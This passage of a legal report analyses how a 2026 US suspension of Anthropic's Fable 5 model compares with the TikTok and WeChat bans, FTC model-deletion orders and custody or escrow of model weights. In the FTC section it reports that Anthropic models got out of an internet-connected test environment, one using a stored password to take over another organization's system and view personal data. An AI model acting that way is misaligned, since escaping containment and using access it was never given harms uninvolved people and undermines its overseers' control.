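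"Serious questions" is an easier standard than a likelihood of winning. Federal courts in California accept it when the hardships tip sharply in the plaintiff's favor. Courts in Washington, D.C., may not, because Nichols read the D.C. Circuit's opinions as leaning toward requiring a clear showing on every part of the test. Legion filed its suit over Fable in Washington, so it would probably have had to meet the harder standard.

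The WeChat users also argued that the ban exceeded IEEPA, which doesn't let the President regulate personal communications. On the evidence so far, Beeler could not say that they were likely to win on this point.

### The exemption for informational materials

TikTok and ByteDance sued in Washington and relied mainly on IEEPA. The statute does not grant the power to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials". This exemption, known as the Berman Amendment, covers materials in any format, whether or not the exchange is commercial. Congress listed examples, including publications, films, photographs, artworks and news wire feeds.

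The government had three main answers. It said it was regulating only deals between businesses and had left users free to post what they liked. It cited *Walsh v. Brady* (1991), in which the D.C. Circuit upheld restrictions on travel to Cuba even though they made it harder for a dealer to import Cuban posters. It also argued that Congress could not have meant to stop a president from keeping a foreign government out of U.S. data services.

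Nichols rejected the first argument because of the word "indirectly". The department's memo showed that it wanted to reduce the number of Americans on TikTok, eventually to zero, and people who cannot use the app cannot exchange videos on it. He distinguished the Cuban case because paying for a trip is only loosely connected to importing a poster, whereas TikTok exists mainly to carry the protected material. On September 27, hours before the first deadline, he blocked the app-store prohibition and put off ruling on the others.

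Meanwhile, three TikTok creators had sued in Philadelphia. Davis Wright Tremaine's *TikTok Creators Win Injunction Halting Trump Administration TikTok Ban* (2021) reports that they lost their first motion on September 26 but won their second, against the November prohibitions. Judge Wendy Beetlestone ruled for them on October 30. ASIL Insights (2021) quotes her objection that the government's reading ignored Congress's "deliberate insertion of the word 'indirectly'".

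On December 7, Nichols blocked the remaining prohibitions too. According to the law firm Wiley's *Another Court Loss for President’s TikTok Ban, Questions Loom About the Future*, he added a second ground, that Commerce had probably violated the APA by failing to consider workable alternatives to a ban.

### Biden withdraws the orders

Biden revoked both orders on June 9, 2021, and told the Commerce Department to assess apps linked to foreign adversaries case by case. The government then dropped its appeals, so no appeals court decided whether Nichols and Beetlestone had read the exemption correctly. Another judge would be free to disagree with them.

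Biden's withdrawal of the 2020 ban left a second order against TikTok in place. A week after the ban, Trump had ordered ByteDance to sell everything that supported TikTok's American operations. ByteDance challenged that order in the D.C. Circuit, which paused the case in February 2021 so that the new administration could review the matter and negotiate. The talks lasted through 2022. Officials decided that ByteDance's proposed security agreement did not reduce the risks enough, and the two sides never completed one.

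### A ban written by Congress

On April 24, 2024, Biden signed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which made it unlawful to help distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States from January 19, 2025, 270 days later. The act targeted app stores and hosts, as the 2020 orders had, but unlike those orders it specified how the owner could lift the ban, through a "qualified divestiture".

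A divestiture qualifies only if the President finds that a foreign adversary no longer controls the app and that the American business will have no "operational relationship" with its former owner. Such a relationship includes any cooperation on the recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses which videos each person sees. The President could delay the ban once, for up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was making progress.

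IEEPA's exemption no longer helped TikTok, because Congress had written a new law instead of relying on the President's emergency powers. TikTok and a group of its users could challenge that law only under the Constitution. They lost in the D.C. Circuit in December 2024 and appealed.

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the challengers in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on January 17, 2025. It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. The Court used intermediate scrutiny because the act did not single out any message, and its aim of preventing China from collecting the data of 170 million Americans had nothing to do with what they said. Under that standard, a law must further an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

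The act passed this test. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand its data because it had better ways of spying, but the Court deferred substantially to the predictions of Congress and the executive. It also noted that the ban was conditional, since ByteDance could end it by selling TikTok. The government's second reason for the act was that China might secretly manipulate what Americans saw. The Court did not decide whether that reason was acceptable, because it concluded that Congress would have passed the act over the data concern alone.

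The justices had taken the case only a month earlier and stressed that their ruling was narrow. They wrote that a law aimed at any other speaker would need "a distinct inquiry". They relied only on the public record, ignoring classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers had not been allowed to see. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not all the reasoning, was pleased that they had left that evidence out.

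### A law in force that nobody enforced

TikTok shut itself down on the evening of January 18, 2025, although the Biden administration had said it would leave enforcement to Trump. It restored service the next day, after Trump promised to delay the ban. On January 20, his first day in office, Trump told the Attorney General not to enforce the act for 75 days. He claimed that the act interfered with his constitutional responsibility for national security, according to The Race to the Bottom's *TikTok's Journey to the West*.

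A promise like this leaves the law in place, so the companies that TikTok depended on still risked large fines. Savage reports that the act allows civil fines of up to $5,000 per user. For 170 million users, the maximum would be $850 billion. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until February 13, by which time Attorney General Pam Bondi had assured them in writing that they would not be liable. Other recipients of letters included the cloud computing providers Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

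Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government’s Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, calls the legal theory behind these letters radical because it would let a president nullify Congress's foreign affairs powers whenever they were inconvenient. The objection is hard to answer, since Congress had allowed only one 90-day delay, with conditions, and Trump ordered five delays totaling about a year.

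He signed the fifth on September 25, 2025, in an order that also approved a sale plan. The deal closed in January 2026, and a new company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over the American app. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the act would treat the venture as foreign-controlled. Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX together hold 45%.

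Whether this sale met the act's conditions is still in dispute. In March 2026, two software engineers who own shares in TikTok's competitors asked the D.C. Circuit to declare the extensions and the deal unlawful. They say ByteDance still owns the algorithm and runs TikTok's e-commerce and advertising, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Sued Over Sale of TikTok’s US Entity*. A former TikTok employee has joined them under a pseudonym. *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) describes him as having detailed knowledge of a "deep and ongoing" relationship between the two companies.

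The government has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the petitioners sued too late and that shareholders can't sue over a fall in the value of their stock. The case was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*. The case shows how hard it is to challenge non-enforcement in court. The companies that broke the law with the government's approval had no reason to sue, and almost everyone else will struggle to show an injury.

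A separate 2022 act required federal agencies to keep TikTok off their devices, and this restriction outlasted the sale by about half a year. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the ban covered only apps from companies in which ByteDance has a controlling stake. On August 10, Vought (2026), in *Rescission of M-23-13*, withdrew the White House guidance that had put the ban into practice. Congress had not changed the law, and Masnick (2026), in *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again*, argues that on a plain reading it still applies, noting that users never had to switch to a new app.

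### Oracle as custodian

Oracle has been part of almost every plan to keep TikTok running. In 2020, Trump informally approved a deal in which Oracle and Walmart would have helped create a new American company to run the app, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That deal fell through. In 2022, TikTok began sending its American traffic through Oracle's servers, and offered to let Oracle inspect its source code and build the app from the inspected code.

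The government did not think this was enough. Justice Department lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that TikTok had about two billion lines of code, which Oracle had estimated it would need three years to review. By then programmers in China would have rewritten much of it. The Supreme Court also cited the difficulty of monitoring what data passed between TikTok and ByteDance.

Under the 2026 deal, Oracle does much the same work for a different owner. MeriTalk reports that Oracle's cloud stores the user data, and Creator Handbook's *U.S. Lifts TikTok Ban on Federal Government Devices* adds that the cloud also holds the recommendation algorithm. The joint venture is retraining the algorithm on American data and has named Oracle as the security partner that helps check the source code. A custodian that both hosts and inspects the software can confirm that the version in use is the one it inspected.

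Oracle has a conflict of interest, though. As one of the venture's three managing investors, it would lose money if it found a problem serious enough to shut TikTok down. During 2025, it was also one of the companies that needed the Attorney General's promise not to enforce the act. Outsiders have little way to check Oracle's work. When the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that TikTok was now safe for government devices, it relied on a letter from the joint venture's general counsel.

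A custodian could similarly hold an AI model's weights, run the model on its own servers and confirm that the developer had not replaced the approved version or removed a safety classifier. The model could stay in use meanwhile, as TikTok did. Inspection would be harder than with source code, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code. The custodian would have to test the model's behavior instead, and could still miss a jailbreak.

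### Which lessons apply to an AI model

The June 2026 order differed from both TikTok bans in its legal basis, and also in how quickly it took effect.

| | 2020 orders | 2024 act | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | IEEPA | The act itself | ECRA |
| Who had to act | App stores, hosts and network companies | App stores and hosts | Anthropic |
| Time before it took effect | At least 45 days | 270 days | None |
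| Exemption for informational materials | Yes | No | No |
| Where to challenge it | District courts, including under the APA | The D.C. Circuit only | District courts, but without the APA's grounds for review |

Of the lessons from the bans, the exemption that saved TikTok in 2020 is therefore the least applicable here. ECRA has no equivalent, although Legion raised the argument in its complaint. Even under IEEPA, a model's answers might not qualify. Harvard Law Review describes the exemption in the Treasury's sanctions rules as covering preexisting materials, and Fable's answer does not exist until someone asks for it. The exemption also has exceptions, including for some exports controlled under ECRA's predecessor. A judge might well decide that these exceptions cover instructions for a cyberattack.

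The government would also face difficulties if it used IEEPA against an American developer. The emergency that Trump declared in 2019 concerns technology supplied by foreign adversaries. Harvard Law Review calls that emergency an ill fit for the Fable order because it was designed to target imports.

The WeChat case is more useful because users won it on constitutional grounds that do not depend on IEEPA. American users of a suspended model could make a similar claim. But Peng's clients had no other app to use, while Fable's users still had older Claude models and several competitors. They would struggle to persuade a judge that losing one model for 18 days closed off a whole means of communication.

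Under *TikTok v. Garland*, a court would probably defer to officials' predictions about who might misuse a model, which makes such a claim harder to win. But the Court was upholding an act of Congress that followed years of investigation and negotiation, while the model was suspended by a letter sent the day after a phone call. The Court also accepted the act because the concern about data collection had nothing to do with what people said on TikTok. An order against a model that explains how to exploit software flaws is at least partly about the content of its output, so a judge might apply a stricter test.

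An injunction against a model's suspension could also cover fewer people than the WeChat injunction did. Beeler blocked the WeChat ban nationwide because the app is a network, and it would be of little use to the plaintiffs if their friends and clients could not use it. That reasoning might survive *Trump v. CASA*, since a narrower injunction would not give the plaintiffs complete relief. The same reasoning would not help a suspended model's other customers, because Legion could use Fable even if they could not.

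Timing may matter more than any of these doctrines. The 2020 orders gave the apps' defenders at least 45 days, and judges ruled just before the deadlines, so users saw no interruption. After Lutnick's letter, an injunction would have had to restore Fable rather than keep it running.

A promise of non-enforcement would probably not have restored Fable quickly either. The penalties in the TikTok act are civil, but violating ECRA can be a crime, and a later administration might not honor its predecessor's promise. Anthropic would have wanted the promise in writing, as would Amazon, Google and Microsoft before they put the model back on their clouds.

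## Federal Trade Commission orders to delete models, and how they are undone

Since 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has made several companies delete models or algorithms, mostly because they had built them with data they should not have used. Neither the export order nor the TikTok bans required anyone to destroy software. A company can sometimes get an FTC deletion order lifted later, but by then it has usually deleted the model.

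### From subpoena to order

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A company deceives consumers if it misleads them about something likely to affect their choices, such as what it does with their photos. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

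An investigation often involves a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents, written answers or testimony. If a company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal judge to enforce the demand. The commissioners can vote to issue a complaint once they have "reason to believe" that the company broke the law. A case can then go three ways:

- **Settlement.** The company signs a consent order. The FTC takes public comments for 30 days and then decides whether to make the order final.
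- **Agency trial.** An administrative law judge hears the case. The commissioners have the last word within the agency and can order the company to stop the practice.
- **Federal court.** The FTC asks a judge for an injunction.

The FTC would need a court order to take a model offline quickly. A judge can grant a preliminary injunction before the agency issues its complaint, but the injunction lapses if the agency does not issue the complaint within the period the judge sets, up to 20 days. Lutnick did not need a judge's approval for his June letter, and he set no end date.

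### Everalbum

Everalbum, a small California company, ran a photo-storage app called Ever. In 2017 it added a feature that used facial recognition to group photos by the people in them. According to the FTC, the company later told users that it would not apply facial recognition unless they turned it on. In fact it was on by default, and until April 2019 most users could not turn it off. Only those in Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the European Union had a choice.

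Everalbum also extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public images to make four datasets for developing facial recognition. It used the technology developed from one of these datasets in the app and in services it sold to other businesses. It had promised to delete users' photos when they closed their accounts, but it kept all of them until at least October 2019.

The company settled in January 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations, and the order became final that May. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos and videos from closed accounts. It had 90 days to delete the numerical descriptions of faces that it had made without consent, along with "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" its users' biometric information. Because of the words "in part", Everalbum also had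 to delete models developed from a mix of that information and public images.

Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, compared the remedy to making a company give up money it had earned by deception. The law firm Weil (2021) quotes her as saying that violators should surrender "not only the ill-gotten data, but also the benefits", which here meant the algorithms. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) thought this was the first time the FTC had required a company to delete intellectual property as well as data. But in 2019 the FTC had ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm that did not contest the case, to destroy algorithms derived from Facebook users' data.

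The FTC relied mainly on Everalbum to confirm the deletion. The company had to send sworn statements that it had deleted everything, file a compliance report after a year and keep records for ten years. FTC staff could demand more records on ten days' notice, interview willing employees and pose as customers. The order did not provide for an independent inspector to search the company's servers.

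Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, reported in 2022 that it had confirmed the deletions on time. Losing its old models evidently did not put it out of business. It had closed the Ever app before the settlement and now sold facial recognition only to businesses and governments. It said it had trained its current models on public datasets, photos of consenting employees and images from foreign suppliers who had to obtain consent, and that these models ranked among the best in the world in vendor tests.

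The company did not pay a fine either. When the World Privacy Forum complained about this, the FTC (2021) replied that section 5 does not allow civil penalties for a first offense. Each later violation of the order could bring a civil penalty of up to $43,280.

### WW and Rite Aid

The FTC's next case also involved a fine and a court order. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo offered a weight-management app to children as young as eight and collected their data without their parents' permission. The Justice Department announced in March 2022 that the companies would pay $1.5 million. They also had to destroy any models they had built with the children's data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* notes that the FTC had not previously used this remedy under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which,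 unlike section 5, allows a fine for a first offense. The FTC reported that a federal court approved the order, so keeping a copy of the models would violate a court order.

In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission filed a complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over errors in its use of facial recognition. Rite Aid had used the technology in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters, and false matches had led employees to follow or accuse innocent customers. The company agreed to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, to tell its outside suppliers to do the same, and not to use facial recognition for security for five years. After that, it could use a new system that met the order's safeguards, so the settlement combined deletion with something like a suspension.

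### Could the FTC delete a frontier model?

These were small or specialized systems, and the FTC does not appear to have ordered anyone to delete a frontier model. Developers have no fully reliable way to remove particular people's data from a trained model. An order worded like Everalbum's might therefore require a company that had improperly used a small set of customer conversations to destroy a frontier model trained mostly on other text.

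The developer would have good grounds to challenge a deletion order. Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid settled, and Cambridge Analytica did not defend itself, so none tested in court whether the FTC can impose deletion on a company that objects. In *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946), the Supreme Court said the agency's remedy must be reasonably related to the violation. The FTC had banned a coat maker's misleading brand name, and the Court sent the case back because the agency had not properly considered whether a milder remedy would be enough. A developer could similarly offer to retrain the model without the disputed data while keeping the old one in service.

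Checking the deletion would also be harder with a frontier developer. A false sworn statement is perjury, which is probably enough to deter a startup with a few servers from lying. A frontier developer may have copies on several companies' clouds, and its executives may not know about every one. Everalbum's order bound anyone who had notice of it and was actively helping the company, and similar wording might cover a cloud host.

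### Ways out of an order

| Way out | Who can start it | What they have to show | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to a federal court | A company that fought the case and lost | The FTC misread the law or lacked evidence | Within 60 days |
| Petition to reopen | The company | Changed facts or law require a different order, or the public interest does | The FTC has 120 days to decide |
| Reopening by the FTC | The commissioners | The same | The company gets 30 days to respond, but can waive this |
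| Motion to a judge | Either side, if a court issued the order | Usually, a significant change in facts or law | Within a reasonable time |
| Expiry | Nobody | Nothing | Often after 20 years |

A company that settles normally gives up the right to seek judicial review. Everalbum waived all such rights, so its main way out was to persuade the FTC to change its mind. A company can sometimes negotiate better terms. The FTC's order against the tax preparer H&R Block lets the company request looser obligations if Intuit, a competitor that was fighting a similar order in court, ends up with less restrictive ones. An AI developer that settled before its competitors would want a similar clause.

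These procedures can be too slow to prevent a model's deletion. Everalbum had 90 days to delete its models, but the FTC can take 120 days to answer a petition, so a company that petitioned on the first day might have to delete its model a month before getting an answer. Appealing does not automatically pause an order, which takes effect after 60 days unless the FTC or a court grants a stay.

Other litigation might delay deletion of the weights. Everalbum's order let the company keep anything it had a legal duty to preserve, including evidence in a pending lawsuit. The company had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why, and delete it within 30 days after the duty ended. A frontier developer facing copyright suits could plausibly have to preserve a model for years, which such a clause would allow, and a court might impound a copy. If the FTC's order were lifted in the meantime, there would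 still be a copy to restore.

Everalbum's order expires in 2041, unless a new complaint in federal court alleges a violation, which would restart the 20-year term. The company's remaining duties, such as getting consent before it uses consumers' faces, end when the order expires.

### The reversal in Rytr

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that had a tool for writing customer reviews. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the FTC accused the company in September 2024 of helping people post fake reviews, in one of five cases it called Operation AI Comply. The FTC alleged in its complaint that the tool produced genuine-sounding reviews from minimal input and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands, according to Hogan Lovells, another law firm. Rytr settled that December and accepted a ban on offering any service for generating reviews. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson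 and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

Ferguson became chairman the next month. In July 2025 the White House told the FTC, in its AI Action Plan, to review its past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC set aside the Rytr order on December 22, 2025, its first action under that plan, according to Inside Privacy. Ferguson and Mark Meador made the decision. They were the only members of the five-seat commission at the time, and both are Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast.

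The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* rests on the public interest and does not claim that the facts had changed. It finds that the complaint did not describe a violation of section 5. Rytr had not written deceptive marketing itself, and its tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for the customer to edit. The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew its subscribers were breaking the law, or that anyone had published one of the reviews. The unfairness claim also failed, because the complaint did not show that consumers were likely to be injured or that any injury outweighed the tool's benefits. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the same theory would condemn the makers of "pencils, paper, printers" and anything else someone might use to write a false advertisement.

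The lack of evidence of publication does weaken the original case. The comparison with pencils is less convincing, because a pencil does not invent details about a product its user has never tried. The 2024 complaint alleged that Rytr's tool did this, and that it had little or no legitimate use.

The procedure is also open to objection. The commissioners faulted the complaint for leaving out facts, but Rytr had settled, so the commission had not needed to prove its case at trial. Rytr then agreed to the reversal and waived its right to notice and 30 days to respond, so neither party had any reason to defend the order. The main things that had changed since 2024 were the commission's members and what the White House wanted. The reversal was probably lawful, because commissioners have broad legal discretion over what the public interest requires, but it means that a consent order may last only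 as long as the majority that approved it.

Rytr could offer its review tool again after the commissioners set aside their order, because the order had banned a service. Setting aside the Everalbum order would not have restored the models the company had to delete. The commissioners could not have set aside the WW order themselves, because that would take a judge.

### The 2026 investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

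The FTC began investigating the leading AI developers in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the agency was also looking into METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands cover documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026).

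The Federal Trade Commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on October 26, the day the company was pitching its stock offering to investors. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies also received demands. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

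Some of the incidents happened during tests. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models got out of a test environment that was connected to the internet by mistake. In one, an early version of a model found a stored password, took control of another organization's system and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

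An unfairness claim over these incidents would avoid the problem in Rytr, because the developer was running the models itself. But the FTC would have to show a substantial injury to consumers, and one person's data is weak evidence of that. It could more easily bring a deception case if the documents showed that a company had advertised safeguards it knew did not work. The usual remedy would be a ban on further misstatements, perhaps with a required security program and outside audits, which would not take a model out of service.

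The privacy questions are the most likely to lead to a deletion order. If a developer had trained a model on conversations it had promised not to use, the case would closely resemble Everalbum's. There is no public evidence that the FTC has found such training at either company or filed a complaint against either one.

This commission would find it harder to bring a claim that a model is dangerous because customers could misuse it. Ferguson, who is still chairman, would have to explain why a general-purpose model with many honest uses is different from Rytr's writing tool. But he has also said that companies should not release unsafe AI systems, and he co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House group that responded to Anthropic's incidents in October by requiring AI companies to report and fix such problems immediately.

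A settlement with the FTC might not end a developer's consumer-protection troubles, because states can bring their own cases, which the FTC cannot settle or withdraw. On the day the agency sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

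## Who holds the weights: escrow, cloud hosts and court custody

Anthropic kept the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 throughout the 18-day suspension, and Amazon almost certainly kept copies too. No agency or court is known to have ordered anyone to hand over the weights, lock them away or delete them.

The license requirement in Lutnick's letter, which News Times quoted, limited where the weights could be sent and who could receive them, but it let existing holders keep them. Anthropic probably kept running the model privately, because it spent the two weeks training a new safety classifier, which Commerce Department researchers then tested.

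### Where the copies were

Rozenshtein wrote that when a company serves a model over an API, "the weights never leave Anthropic's servers", but this was probably not true of Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to several developers' models. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon keeps a separate account for each developer in each region and copies the developer's software into it. Amazon's staff own these accounts, and the developers cannot access them.

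Amazon's arrangement prevents developers from reading customers' prompts, and it also meant that Anthropic could not switch off the Bedrock copy by itself. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces the notice of June 12 in which Amazon told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions".

At least one copy of the weights may have been abroad. Channy (2026) announced on Amazon's blog that Bedrock was offering Fable 5 from Northern Virginia and Stockholm. Amazon can route requests between regions, so this does not prove that the weights were in Sweden. If they were, they had arrived before June 12, while nobody yet needed a license to send them. Amazon could have left them there during the suspension, but sending them on to another country would have been a reexport.

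Customers could also reach Claude in other ways, and the custodian was not always the company that sent the bill.

| Route to the model | Who controlled the machines holding the weights | Who ran the model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own app and API | Anthropic, partly on rented computers | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Probably Anthropic | Anthropic |
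| Microsoft Foundry, in May 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry, from about late June | Microsoft | Anthropic |

A support reply on Microsoft Q&A describes the May arrangement at Microsoft, and Microsoft described the later one when it announced that it now hosted Claude on its own cloud, Azure. Anthropic could therefore probably stop the model for Foundry customers on June 12 without Microsoft's help.

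Fable was working on Bedrock again on July 1, according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The quick return suggests that Amazon had kept its copy of the weights, although Anthropic could have sent them again.

### What a cloud host can cut off, and on whose instructions

A host that runs the model itself can block one customer, remove the model from its catalogue or delete its copy. If the developer runs the model on the host's machines, the host can still turn off the machines or close customers' accounts. The host usually can't repair a faulty safeguard, because the developer's engineers built it.

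The host's contract with the developer normally determines when the host has to act on a request like Anthropic's. Lutnick did not address his letter to Amazon, but the EAR gave Amazon another reason to comply. They forbid anyone from storing, transporting or servicing a controlled item while knowing that an export violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. If a prompt counts as an export, Amazon would have risked its own violation by serving Fable to a Canadian customer that night.

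A court order against the developer can bind the host too. Under the federal rules, an injunction covers the parties, their agents and anyone who has notice of it and actively helps them. A host that kept serving a model at the developer's request, knowing a judge had forbidden it, could be in contempt. If the developer asks the host to restore the model and the host isn't sure the order has ended, the host will probably wait, as Apple and Google did with TikTok.

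Foreign customers can still lose access to an American model if it runs on servers outside the United States. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that hosting on French soil might give France some leverage with US authorities, but would not stop them from cutting off an American service. The company that controls the servers would still have to obey a US government order.

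A cloud company makes a convenient custodian because it already has the weights and the chips to run them. It may not be a neutral one. Amazon hosted Fable, had invested billions in Anthropic, and had itself given the government the jailbreak report. (Oracle's position in the TikTok venture raises a similar concern.)

Amazon's documentation once called this kind of storage "escrow". A reply quoted in AWS re:Post's *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible* describes an "escrow account" to which each developer uploads its models. No customer had a right to receive the weights if something went wrong, so this was not escrow in the usual commercial sense.

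### Commercial escrow

Businesses have long used escrow to protect themselves in case a software supplier collapses. The supplier, called the depositor, gives a copy of its source code to an escrow agent. The customer, called the beneficiary, receives the code only if an agreed event occurs. Escode's *Software escrow clause* lists insolvency, the end of support and failure to maintain the software as typical release conditions.

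The escrow agent needs a current and complete copy. Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template*, which covers software that customers use online, gives the supplier 20 business days to make the first deposit and requires another after each new release. The supplier must also get any permissions needed from third parties whose code it uses.

A deposit can be useless if nobody has tested it. Escode sells two levels of testing. In one, it confirms that the supplier can rebuild the program from the deposited code in the supplier's own environment. In the other, Escode tries to rebuild it in a clean environment it has created. This is a better test because the supplier's computers may contain a necessary file that nobody remembered to deposit.

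A bankrupt company can usually *reject* a contract that both sides still have to perform. The company stops performing, and the other side is left with a claim for damages that it may never collect. In 1985 a federal appeals court let a bankrupt licensor use rejection to end a customer's right to use its technology. Congress responded in 1988 by adding section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code (11 U.S.C.).

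If a bankrupt licensor rejects the license, the customer can now choose to keep its rights to the intellectual property as they stood before the bankruptcy, for as long as the contract lasts, provided it keeps paying royalties. It also keeps its rights under supplementary agreements, such as an escrow contract, and the licensor may not interfere with the customer's right to get the material from the escrow agent. But the customer can't make the licensor fix bugs or supply new versions.

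An ordinary API customer would probably get little from section 365(n), because it has bought a service and has no license to the weights. An escrow contract would have to grant that license from the start, even if the customer could use it only after a release. It is safer to base the release on the supplier's failure to provide the service than on its insolvency or bankruptcy filing, because terms triggered merely by those events are often unenforceable in bankruptcy.

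**What to deposit.** Standard escrow agreements typically do not address weights, training data or prompt libraries, according to Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow*. ITWeb's *Is escrow necessary or relevant to AI?* adds documentation, deployment instructions and the software that coordinates the model's work. Both articles promote escrow, but they are right that weights alone are not enough. For a model like Fable, a usable deposit would need at least the following:

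| Item | Why the weights are not enough without it |
|---|---|
| The model's architecture and the software that runs it | The weights are only numbers, and the software has to know how to combine them |
| The tokenizer, which converts text into numbers the model can process | With the wrong tokenizer, the answers are gibberish |
| Safety classifiers and their settings | Without them, the customer gets something close to Mythos 5 |
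| Claude Opus 4.8, or another fallback model | Fable's classifiers divert blocked requests to it |
| Standard prompts and connections to other software | Customers have built their own systems around the model's usual behavior |
| Hardware requirements and operating instructions | The model has to run across many chips at once |
| Test questions with recorded answers, and a digital fingerprint of each file | The agent needs to check that it has the version customers used |

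The customer also needs enough computing power and engineers who can run the model, so only a large company could realistically take over a frontier model this way. A cloud host might do it for a group of customers.

Escrow would not have helped Legion in June. It protects customers from a supplier that fails, but Anthropic was solvent and still supporting its products, so the usual release conditions would not have applied. Even if the contract had listed a government suspension as a condition, sending the weights to Legion's developers in Canada would plainly have been an export, and escrow doesn't create a right to receive something the law forbids anyone to send.

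### How a court can take custody

Courts have several ways to control disputed property, but Congress and the courts developed them for purposes other than suspending a dangerous AI model.

| Measure | Who can ask for it | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret seizure | The owner of stolen weights | An officer takes the thief's copy and the court stores it offline |
| Copyright impoundment | A copyright owner who is suing | The court takes or seals the disputed copies during the case |
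| Receivership | Often a creditor or a federal agency | A receiver controls them and may keep the model running |
| Preservation of evidence | Usually nobody has to ask | The developer keeps a copy and can go on using it |

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret ask a federal judge to order the seizure of property without warning the person who has it (18 U.S.C. § 1836(b)(2)). The judge may agree only in "extraordinary circumstances". The owner must show, among other things, that the person probably obtained the secret improperly, would evade an ordinary injunction, and would hide or destroy the material if warned.

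A federal officer carries out the seizure, and the owner may not take part. The court must then protect the material from physical and electronic access. Until a hearing, nobody may connect a seized storage device to a network without both sides' consent. The court can also appoint a special master, a neutral expert who finds the trade secret and separates it from unrelated files.

The hearing must take place within seven days of the order, unless those affected agree to another date. If the owner doesn't prove that the seizure was justified, the judge must end or modify it. Anyone harmed by a wrongful or excessive seizure can sue for damages. In *Mission Capital Advisors v. Romaka* (2016), a New York judge ordered a seizure against a former employee who had failed to appear at a hearing, and limited it to the company's contact lists.

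Anthropic could use this procedure against someone who stole Fable's weights, but the Commerce Department could not use it against Anthropic, which owns them. The statute requires misconduct by the person who loses the property, so Anthropic normally could not seize an innocent cloud company's server even if a thief had stored a copy of the weights there. Anthropic would have to ask for an injunction ordering the cloud company to block the thief's account.

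**Impoundment.** Under copyright law, a court could take weights away from the developer itself. While a case is pending, a judge may impound copies that the plaintiff says infringe its rights, as well as articles that can be used to reproduce such copies (17 U.S.C. § 503). The judge sets the terms and could leave the weights on the developer's servers under seal. After a final judgment, the judge can order the weights destroyed. In its 2023 suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times asked for the destruction of any model that incorporates its articles.

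A plaintiff who claims that a model's weights infringe copyright has to explain how a file of numbers contains a copy of an article. In November 2025 an English judge held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photos used to train it, but a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they could reproduce. An American judge who agreed with the Munich court would still have to decide whether to shut down a model with millions of users over a small part of what it had learned. Damages would usually be more proportionate.

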